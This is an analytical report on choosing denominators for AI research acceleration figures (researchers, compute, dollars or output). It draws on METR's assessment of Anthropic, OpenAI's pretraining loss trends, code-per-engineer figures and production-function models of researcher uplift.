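# Choosing denominators for AI research acceleration figures: researchers, compute, dollars or output

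## What an acceleration figure measures and where a denominator enters

AI developers now have their own models write code, run experiments and analyse results. Several developers and some outside evaluators publish estimates of how much this speeds up work on the next generation of models. These estimates have begun to have consequences for safety policy, such as Anthropic's, which has a formal threshold for progress at twice the old pace, provided AI plausibly caused the doubling (summarised in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The estimates are hard to compare because some give progress per year and others divide progress by the number of researchers, computing power or money.

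*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, draws on eleven weeks evaluators spent with the company's internal data. It estimates that Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's staff also grew, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书里的秘密*, a Chinese article on the company's stock-market filing. If the staff grew at a steady rate between the reported counts, the average workforce was about three and a half times as large in the later period, and the rate of progress per employee fell by roughly 40 percent. This count is a crude stand-in for researchers because it includes sales, legal and support staff, but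 the rate of progress per researcher would not have risen at all if the number of researchers had merely doubled.

Two other figures for much the same period are far higher, though all four can be true at once. 梁 reports that an average Anthropic engineer produced over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Cotra cites what staff told colleagues informally, that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

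### Baseline, numerator and denominator

In this report, an *acceleration figure* measures how much faster AI research goes than it did in a stated earlier period, or than it would go without AI help. The earlier period, or the imagined case without AI, is the *baseline*.

METR's factor of two has a historical baseline, so more staff, more chips, better data, AI agents or anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to it. The evaluators had to judge AI's contribution separately. They guessed that it was about 80 percent, with substantial uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the rise (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the judgement. The twelvefold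 figure has an imagined baseline, because staff compare their work with the same work done without AI. This excludes the effects of hiring and new chips, but the answer depends on what staff believe about a situation they are no longer in.

The *numerator* is whatever counts as progress or output. METR used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, the current pace is 1.9 times the earlier one. The factor drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

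Economic statisticians faced this problem long before it arose in AI. *The OECD Productivity Manual* (Schreyer, 2001) gives an example from the Finnish machinery industry. Measured as total output relative to all inputs, productivity grew 2.1 percent a year in 1990–94 and 3.3 percent in 1994–98, an acceleration of 1.2 percentage points. When only value added is counted, meaning output minus bought-in materials and services, growth rose from 5.7 to 9.8 percent, an acceleration of 4.1 points.

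The *denominator* is what one divides progress or output by, such as researchers, compute or dollars. A figure for *overall pace* measures how fast a developer's models improve per unit of calendar time, regardless of how much went into the work. Schreyer adds that for any ratio of output to input, statisticians must measure the two independently. If they estimate an industry's output from its employment, output per worker can change only by assumption. A developer that measured its research by the number of experiments or agent-hours it ran would have the same problem, since extra compute would raise both the numerator and the denominator.

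### People, compute and money

AI research uses people's time and computing power, and money buys both. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a process in which researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Neither is much use alone, because a test needs both an experiment and chips to run it on.

*Research compute* is the computing that a developer uses for research and development rather than for serving customers. It includes experiments, training and, increasingly, *internal inference*, which means running the developer's own models on its own work, including as agents that do research. A final training run, the large one that produces a model for release, improves the model directly even if the researchers have had no new ideas, so a total that includes such runs measures something different from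 one that excludes them. Internal inference is hard to classify because an agent that writes code does a researcher's job but runs on chips. Counting it as compute rather than labour makes the developer appear to have more equipment and fewer staff.

Dollars put people and chips in a common unit, but spending also depends on prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. The company attributed its operating loss mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Spending therefore grew faster than the resources it paid for, and much of it went to serving customers.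 Progress per dollar could have fallen that quarter without any change in how well the researchers worked.

### From researcher uplift to overall speed-up

Economists write the relation between inputs and output as a *production function*. For AI research, a simple version is

$$Y = (uL)^a \times C^b$$

Y is the pace of progress, L is the number of researchers, and C is research compute, which here excludes final training runs. *Researcher uplift*, u, is the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers achieve with their compute held fixed, so it equals 1 without AI. With an uplift of 10, it is as if each researcher lived through ten working days for every day that passes outside. Cotra stresses that this differs from giving every researcher a team of ten, because teams lose time to coordination.

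The exponents a and b set how strongly the pace responds to each input. If a is one half, quadrupling effective labour (uL) doubles the pace, since the square root of 4 is 2. The examples below use one half for both exponents, close to the 0.55 and 0.45 that Tadepalli takes from the analyst Ryan Greenblatt.

If AI raises u while the developer hires nobody and buys no chips, the pace of progress rises by a factor of u^a, which is smaller than u as long as a is below 1. If a is 0.5, for example, researchers who work four times as fast only double the pace of progress, because they still share the same chips for their experiments. The same laboratory can therefore report a fourfold gain in researcher productivity or a twofold gain in research speed.

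Cotra works back from METR's overall figure to the uplift it implies. Model capability depends on both training compute and software, meaning better algorithms and architectures. For software alone to double the pace of capability progress, software progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight, the labour speed-up is the square of the software speed-up, so between 4 and 9 times.

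The formula above doesn't account for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner, which means that holding the new pace takes a larger and larger uplift. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10, near the 12 that staff report. This agreement is weak support because the guess is very uncertain and the reports are informal.

In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson's best-guess inputs give software progress 3.3 times as fast as today's in a future where AI has automated AI research. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growing compute for the other half, AI progress as a whole is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1, times as fast. The figures 3.3 and 2.1 may therefore come from the same forecast, one for software progress and the other for all AI progress.

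All of this arithmetic assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the true elasticity in AI research is lower than the formula implies, a large uplift with fixed compute increases overall speed by less than a factor of u^a.

### Levels and growth

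People divide progress by an input for two different purposes, and the results behave differently.

A *level ratio* divides output by an input over a single period and is useful for comparing developers. If one developer makes 30 points of progress in a year with 1,000 researchers and another makes 10 points with 200, the first makes 0.03 points per researcher and the second 0.05.

A *growth ratio* compares a developer with its own past. It divides the factor by which the pace of progress has grown by the factor by which an input has grown. If the pace doubles while the number of researchers rises by 60 percent, the ratio is 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25. If the number of researchers stays constant, it doesn't affect the ratio. A developer that doubles its pace has a ratio of 2 ÷ 1 = 2 whether it keeps 200 researchers or 1,000.

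Anthropic's revenue per employee can be used to compare both levels and growth. It was $6.6 million over the twelve months to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That level is nearly three times Apple's, by 梁's comparison, and it is up 4.7-fold from $1.4 million a year earlier.

Acceleration concerns growth rather than levels. A developer with unusually high compute per researcher has an advantage every year when levels per researcher are compared, but in a growth ratio that compute helps only if it is increasing. Growth is also easier to measure. Schreyer points out that comparing productivity levels requires currency conversion, which is tricky and which growth rates avoid. AI research has a similar problem, because there is no agreed way to convert one developer's internal capability index into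 another's.

### Output per worker and total factor productivity

Output per worker accounts for only one input, labour, which economists have long known is a weakness. Workers usually produce more when they get more equipment, as OECD economists explain in *The importance of MFP for economic growth*. A labourer with an excavator shifts more earth than one with a shovel, even if both are equally skilled. For this reason, economists often prefer *total factor productivity* (also called multifactor productivity, or MFP), which divides output by a combination of inputs.

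The standard method goes back to Robert Solow, who in 1957 split growth in output per hour into the part due to more equipment per hour and a remainder, which he took as total factor productivity. In the United States between 1909 and 1949, the remainder made up nearly 90 percent of that growth. In Singapore between 1966 and 1990, by contrast, more equipment per worker accounted for 116 percent of the growth in output per worker and total factor productivity for minus 16 percent, according to the OECD's table. Output per worker rose even though the economy got slightly worse at turning its inputs into output.

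In AI research the equipment is mostly chips. When a and b add up to 1, dividing the production function by the number of researchers gives

$$\frac{Y}{L} = u^a \times \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^b$$

Progress per researcher thus rises with both uplift and compute per researcher. With b at one half, a developer that quadruples its compute per researcher doubles its progress per researcher, even if its AI tools are useless and u stays at 1. The *combined input* is a single index of labour and compute, with each weighted by its contribution to progress (here L^a × C^b). Dividing progress by this index leaves only u^a. In real data, the remainder also includes other influences, such as better management or a lucky discovery.

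A hypothetical developer illustrates how much the results can vary. Over some period, its researcher uplift rises from 1 to 4, its number of researchers grows 2.25 times and its research compute quadruples. If both exponents are one half, the pace of progress increases sixfold (2 × 1.5 × 2).

| Progress divided by | Growth in the denominator | Acceleration figure |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time only (overall pace) | none | 6 |
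| Researchers | 2.25 | 2.7 |
| Research compute | 4 | 1.5 |
| Combined input | 3 | 2 |

The uplift of 4 appears in no row.

In older productivity statistics, a firm's output per worker rises when it outsources work its staff used to do, although, as Schreyer observes, neither the workforce nor the technology need have changed. Similarly, when a researcher hands coding to agents, output per researcher rises and the cost moves to the compute bill, which a per-researcher figure leaves out. The parallel is imperfect because the agents are new technology, but it is a reason to look at internal inference alongside any per-researcher figure.

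Developers publish few of the numbers that these calculations need. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give the main published list of what to track in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Its 14 metrics include researcher headcount, the distribution of compute across research activities, compute's share of research spending and the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. They advise using the metrics together, since no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Anthropic took up part of the idea in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI.

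## The case for measuring output: overall pace and AI's share of the work

The strongest reason to divide progress by time alone is that people outside an AI developer have to adjust to what its models can do, however the developer built them. A software company patching its products or a parliament drafting a law has the same number of months before the next level of capability arrives whether 500 researchers did the work or 5,000, and whether people or machines did it. When models improve twice as fast, everyone else has half as long to prepare for each step.

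Measuring overall pace also avoids much of the accounting, since nobody has to decide who counts as a researcher or whether an agent that writes code is labour or compute. This argument is mostly implicit in what evaluators and developers choose to measure, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes part of it explicitly. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to track progress with one shared measure and to base common safety standards on it.

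### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as they used to, which is a measure of overall pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators worked on the estimate between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also includes benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased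 models.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Mowshowitz thinks METR had a stronger case than it was free to publish. METR is more cautious and writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's acceleration factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's capability index has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. When METR includes all developers' models, the factor falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'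 models.

The figure also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are counted. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier company document put it at about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Outsiders can therefore only partly measure overall pace, even though doing so requires no data on staff or chips.

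METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. Training compute was growing in both periods, but steady exponential growth adds roughly the same number of index points every year, so it can't explain an acceleration. The finding does not cover compute for experiments, which is the basis of Tadepalli's rival account that puts AI's contribution below half. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

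### How the capability index works

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for progress over several years, because models soon score close to 100 percent on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index treats benchmarks like exam questions of differing difficulty. In simplified form, it assumes that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

Here p is a model's score on a benchmark, c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A statistical fit finds the values of c, d and s that best match all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still have comparable values of c if a chain of other models and tests connects them.

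Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, lists GPT-5 at 150.0 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. Anthropic's version links public results with the company's internal ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an independent look at METR's graph, puts the recent trend there at about 29 points a year. If that trend is 1.9 times as fast as the earlier one, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

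That link between internal and public results is weak. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* report that few tests and models appear in both sets of data. When Anthropic scored an early version of Mythos, most benchmarks were also too easy for it, which made its score less certain. Different reasonable selections of benchmarks also emphasized different strengths. These problems probably explain part of the spread between 1.1 and 2.9.

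Even with perfect data, the factor of 1.9 would depend on how the index spaces its points. Converting the whole scale to different units, such as miles to kilometres, would not affect the factor because both slopes would change by the same proportion, but stretching one end of the scale would. If a point near the top represented half as much practical improvement as a point lower down, the pace of practical improvement would not have doubled, and readers could not tell this from the benchmark scores.

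The measured pace also depends on the kind of task. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster on three of its four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure used a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and progress on it remained linear. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while much of the work people would like to use AI for has no clear right answer.

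dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a gentler rise at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits METR's data quite well. This fit keeps most of the acceleration, but it has different implications for planning than METR's, because a steeper slope would shorten the time before next year's models and a jump that has already happened would not.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The other main record of overall pace comes from OpenAI and uses a different scale. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

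overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens (words or parts of words), as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent and the newer model about 47 percent.

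*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead.

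Much of that factor comes from a very slow baseline. GPT-4's loss was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the baseline rate of 0.022 a year. This suggests that OpenAI's base models improved little for some time after GPT-4. If the loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before the break, the same recent progress would be a threefold acceleration.

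gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has an explanation for the slow years and the fast months that needs little help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, by this account, while its researchers went on having ideas. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem, put two years of stored-up research into one model and then caught up on scale in quick steps. The writer does not claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. It fits the flat stretch after GPT-4, and on this account the recent rate should not last once the backlog is gone.

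OpenAI's models show no such break on benchmark indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, covers a METR research note on the mismatch. The Epoch index and a second index, MCI, both stay on trend where the loss bends sharply. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from writing at length before answering. With loss as the numerator, OpenAI's pace of progress rose sevenfold over those months, but with either index it stayed on trend.

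Both scales have drawbacks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gives Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, but explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer that made all its gains in that stage would show no progress in loss. Benchmarks register those gains, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

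Both scales still have an advantage over counting inputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks loss is a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A regulator who counted only chips would miss those efficiency gains.

### AI's share of the work

Output can also serve as the denominator. Dividing the work that AI did by all the work done gives AI's share, which needs no earlier period for comparison and means the same for a developer with 200 people as for one with 5,000. The share also matters for control, because as it grows, people have to check more work that no person did. Anthropic presents such a share as a measure of how far AI, rather than people, is building its own next version.

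The published shares are high or rising fast. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its October securities filing. Anthropic estimates that Claude also led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The company's models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so errors in those ratings would carry over into it.

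However, AI's share of the work does not measure how much AI speeds it up. The table gives three histories that could each have led to AI writing 90 percent of a developer's code.

| Code people write, compared with before AI | AI's share | Total code, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| As much | 90% | 10 times as much |
| Half as much | 90% | 5 times as much |
| A tenth as much | 90% | The same |

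In the last row, AI has merely replaced people, who may be doing something more useful with the time or may have left. In general, total code grows by a factor of h/(1 − s), where s is AI's share and h is the amount people write as a fraction of what they wrote before. The share alone doesn't determine this growth, because h can vary. The share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100 percent. If people keep writing the same amount, total code doubles when the share rises from 90 to 95 percent and grows tenfold when it rises from 90 to 99 percent.

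More code need not mean more progress either. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90 percent of their code would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A later Redwood post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, gave a low-confidence best guess that AI was speeding up research labour at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.55, far less than the 45-fold rise in code per engineer.

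The arithmetic is slightly different for research work. If the amount of work is fixed and AI does 26 percent of it without taking up any human time, people have 74 percent left and finish 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Staff at Anthropic report a far larger gain, twelvefold, but AI also helps with research that people lead. If it made them five times as fast at the remaining 74 percent, all the work would go almost seven times as fast, and AI would still lead 26 percent of it.

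OpenAI's best-known figure uses a different denominator, the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models.

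This success rate could fall while AI became more useful, if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder tasks. It also doesn't translate directly into time saved. If a researcher delegates 100 three-hour tasks, needs half an hour to check each result and has to redo every failure from scratch, the 46 successes save 138 hours and the checks take 50. The researcher then spends 212 hours instead of 300 and works about 1.4 times as fast. If each check took an hour and a half, using the agents would take longer than doing the tasks without them.

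Still, a share is useful for showing change inside one developer when the method stays the same. An increase from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is hard to dismiss as noise, whatever its exact meaning. Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd's forecast is about who will do the work and doesn't estimate how fast the models will then improve.

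### Does it matter what caused the faster pace?

Critics of overall pace object that it credits a developer for hiring more researchers and buying more compute. In the production function with both exponents at one half, a developer that doubles its researchers and its research compute doubles its pace, even if its AI tools are useless. A rival that used AI agents to double its pace, without adding researchers or compute, would have the same figure. Pace alone therefore can't show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

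Defenders of measuring output can answer that the risk is the same in both cases. A model that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous if its developer bought more chips to build it, and the company's engineers have no more time to prepare. This seems right for capabilities that already exist.

It is less convincing as a guide to the future. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, each developer would get the doubling only once. If AI caused it, better models should speed up the research on their successors,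 and the pace should keep rising. METR's guess of 80 percent favours AI as the cause, but the evidence that could settle the matter is largely redacted.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) gives some support for measuring overall pace. Davidson worries about a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable models. A reader who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI supplied much labour should conclude that each unit of research effort yields more progress than people thought. Faster progress therefore means that some link in the loop is stronger than it seemed, whether or not AI supplied much labour.

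That holds only if total research effort grew about as much as expected. If Anthropic's research compute grew much faster than outsiders assumed, as Tadepalli argues, the extra chips could explain the extra progress without any link being stronger. Anthropic's own policy threshold reflects the same concern, since it requires a doubled pace that AI plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold in July.

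## The case for counting per researcher

The overall pace of research can rise through hiring alone, and dividing it by the number of researchers corrects for this. People who ask whether AI speeds up AI research often want to know how much more one person gets done than before, and the per-researcher figure comes closer to measuring that.

Researchers are also fairly easy to count. Personnel departments already keep records of staff by role and salary, so Chan and colleagues expect that reporting headcount would take little new infrastructure. Outsiders can gather some of this information from sites such as LinkedIn.

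A developer that is short of researchers also has an economic reason to track progress per researcher, just as farmers who are short of land track yield per acre. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts compute growth at threefold a year, and few developers could triple their number of good researchers each year. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, whose total staff grew about 2.7-fold a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

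Forecasters also want a per-person figure to help them judge how close a developer is to automating its research completely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research counts such figures among the most useful for this purpose. If AI really made Anthropic's staff as productive as people working four times as fast, Greenblatt's median forecast for fully automated coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

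### Code per engineer at Anthropic

The best-known per-person figures are for lines of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI agents. The company's amended stock-market filing of 2 November gives a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter, which Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes in Spanish. At face value, code per engineer rose 5.6-fold from one quarter to the next.

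The definitions behind the two figures differ.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple | 8 | Over 45 |
| Baseline | 2024, 2021–2024 or 2021–2025 | 2024 |
| Code | Lines merged | Code contributed to the codebase |
| Person | Anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months | Engineer |

Anthropic describes the baseline for the eightfold figure in several ways. Whether it is 2024 alone or 2021–2024 hardly matters, because code per engineer was flat over those four years. Including 2025 would matter a little more. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025. Even if it had been that high all year, an equally weighted average of 2021–2025 would be only 1.3 times the 2024 level. Eight times that average is 10.4 times the 2024 level, which still leaves a factor of more than 4 to explain.

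A broader definition of code could account for a factor of about 2. In May 2026, by Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged to production. The company's leaders put Claude's share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. If people write as much code by hand as they used to, growth in total code is about twice as large on the broader count. The gap was once wider. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put Claude's share nearer 50 percent for merged code and nearer 90 percent for all code that was even slightly useful. However, the November filing refers to code contributed to the codebase, which may exclude throwaway scripts.

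How people are counted could explain another factor of 2. Suppose engineers write nearly all the code, but their share of code authors fell from nearly all in 2024 to half in 2026 because other employees began writing small programs with Claude. Eightfold growth per author would then be sixteenfold growth per engineer.

These three allowances multiply to 5.2, almost the whole gap, but each is generous and they are unlikely to all apply in full. Some of the rise is probably real. Code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If it had grown by another factor of 2.3 in the third quarter, matching the faster of those two increases, it would have reached about 19 times the old level. Definitions would then have to account for only the remaining factor of 2.4.

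The 45-fold figure also implies that Claude's share of the code was well above the 90 percent that Anthropic reports as a minimum. At 90 percent, the remaining tenth would be 4.5 times what an engineer wrote per day in 2024. Claude's share would have to be about 98 percent for people to write no more by hand than they did then. Part of the difference may be code that other software generates automatically, which Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude.

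### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how large the gain might be. The model splits a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Total output is the amount of code raised to the power β, times the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, researcher uplift is

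$$u = M^{\beta}$$

where M is the growth in code per researcher. With half the time spent on coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

Kwa assumed that coding used to take half the time because that is roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and says that a fuller analysis should vary this share. The uplift is 2 if coding took a third of the time and 4.3 if it took 70 percent.

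The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. For other values, Kwa uses

$$u = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{u^{\sigma-1}}$$

Here σ is the elasticity and g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Nobody outside the company observes g, but anyone who knows M and assumes a value for σ can solve the two equations for g and u.

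The value of σ changes the answer little, as the table shows, because two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code is worth little to a researcher who has no new ideas to test. But researchers then also move hours out of coding as it gets faster, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive, and the hours they save go into other work. When code is a good substitute, extra code is worth more, but researchers move hours into coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same eightfold growth. The table's last column applies the same formulas to Anthropic's later figure.

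| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding (8 times the code) | Share of time spent coding (8 times the code) | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The cancellation is a coincidence. To a first approximation, the elasticity has no effect on the result when M is e² (about 7.4), and 8 is close to that. When M is 45, the result depends heavily on the elasticity, which no one has measured.

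Anthropic's experience suggests that code and other work are poor substitutes for each other. The company reports that human code review became a bottleneck as it produced more code. This favours the low end of the range for 45 times the code. But with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, staff would be coding about 550 times as fast per hour and spending only 4 percent of their time on it, close to the 3.5 percent share that Kwa rejected as implausibly low for the second quarter. The most likely explanation is that much of the newer code is worth less per line than the code of 2024.

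Kwa converts researcher uplift into research speed by raising it to the power of 0.55, an exponent taken from Greenblatt. An uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55), and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This may be why Anthropic could write in April 2026 that AI's effect on its pace was well short of a doubling, at a time when its engineers were producing several times as much code.

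Others put the uplift needed for a doubling much higher. Greenblatt uses the same exponent but gets about 5.3, because the calculation covers all AI progress, and roughly a third of that comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up when researchers do. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4, so a doubling would need about 40 if both numbers refer to the same thing. Greenblatt is very sceptical that the requirement is so high.

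### How much of the new code is useful?

Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, but AI tends to write longer code for the same function. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that allowed developers to use AI on only some tasks. The ten who completed both kinds of task wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa takes a rough central value of 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold growth to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, this adjustment lowers the uplift from 2.3–2.7 to 1.8–2.1.

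Kwa doubts that the wordiness of AI-written code explains more than a factor of about 2. AI already wrote most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so most of the later rise to 8 times has another cause.

Perhaps nobody needed the extra code very much. METR's staff now have AI build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete statistical reanalysis as a single sanity check. People may also spend more time coding because it has become fun. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most advances the research. If they don't, more code is weaker evidence of more research.

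The estimate of 2.83 could also be adjusted upwards, because it counts only AI's help with code. If AI made other work even 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22. On balance, Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

One METR colleague who read a draft disagreed, thinking that AI might write code 1.5 times as long and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and the colleague wrote that the argument would then no longer hold. More generally, the colleague objected to drawing so large a conclusion from a single metric.

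If the amount of useful code grew 2.5-fold, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's low-confidence guess of 1.55. The dispute is therefore more about how much of the eightfold growth is useful code than about economic models. Anthropic could narrow it by checking samples of its own code from before and after the increase.

### Faster researchers or more researchers?

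Kwa's calculation uses *serial* uplift, which treats AI as equivalent to making every researcher faster, while *parallel* uplift treats it as equivalent to adding researchers. Greenblatt defines both by what a company would accept in exchange for its AI tools. Its serial uplift is 4 if it would be just as happy for all its staff to work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Its parallel uplift is 4 if it would be just as happy with four times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company.

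A serial uplift, which makes researchers faster, is worth much more than a parallel uplift of the same size, which adds researchers. Suppose a line of research has twelve week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. Researchers who are four times as fast finish it in three weeks, if the chips can run the experiments fast enough. A team four times as large still needs twelve weeks, although it can follow four lines of research at once. The faster team could also complete four lines in twelve weeks by taking them in turn, and it would finish the first line nine weeks earlier than the larger team.

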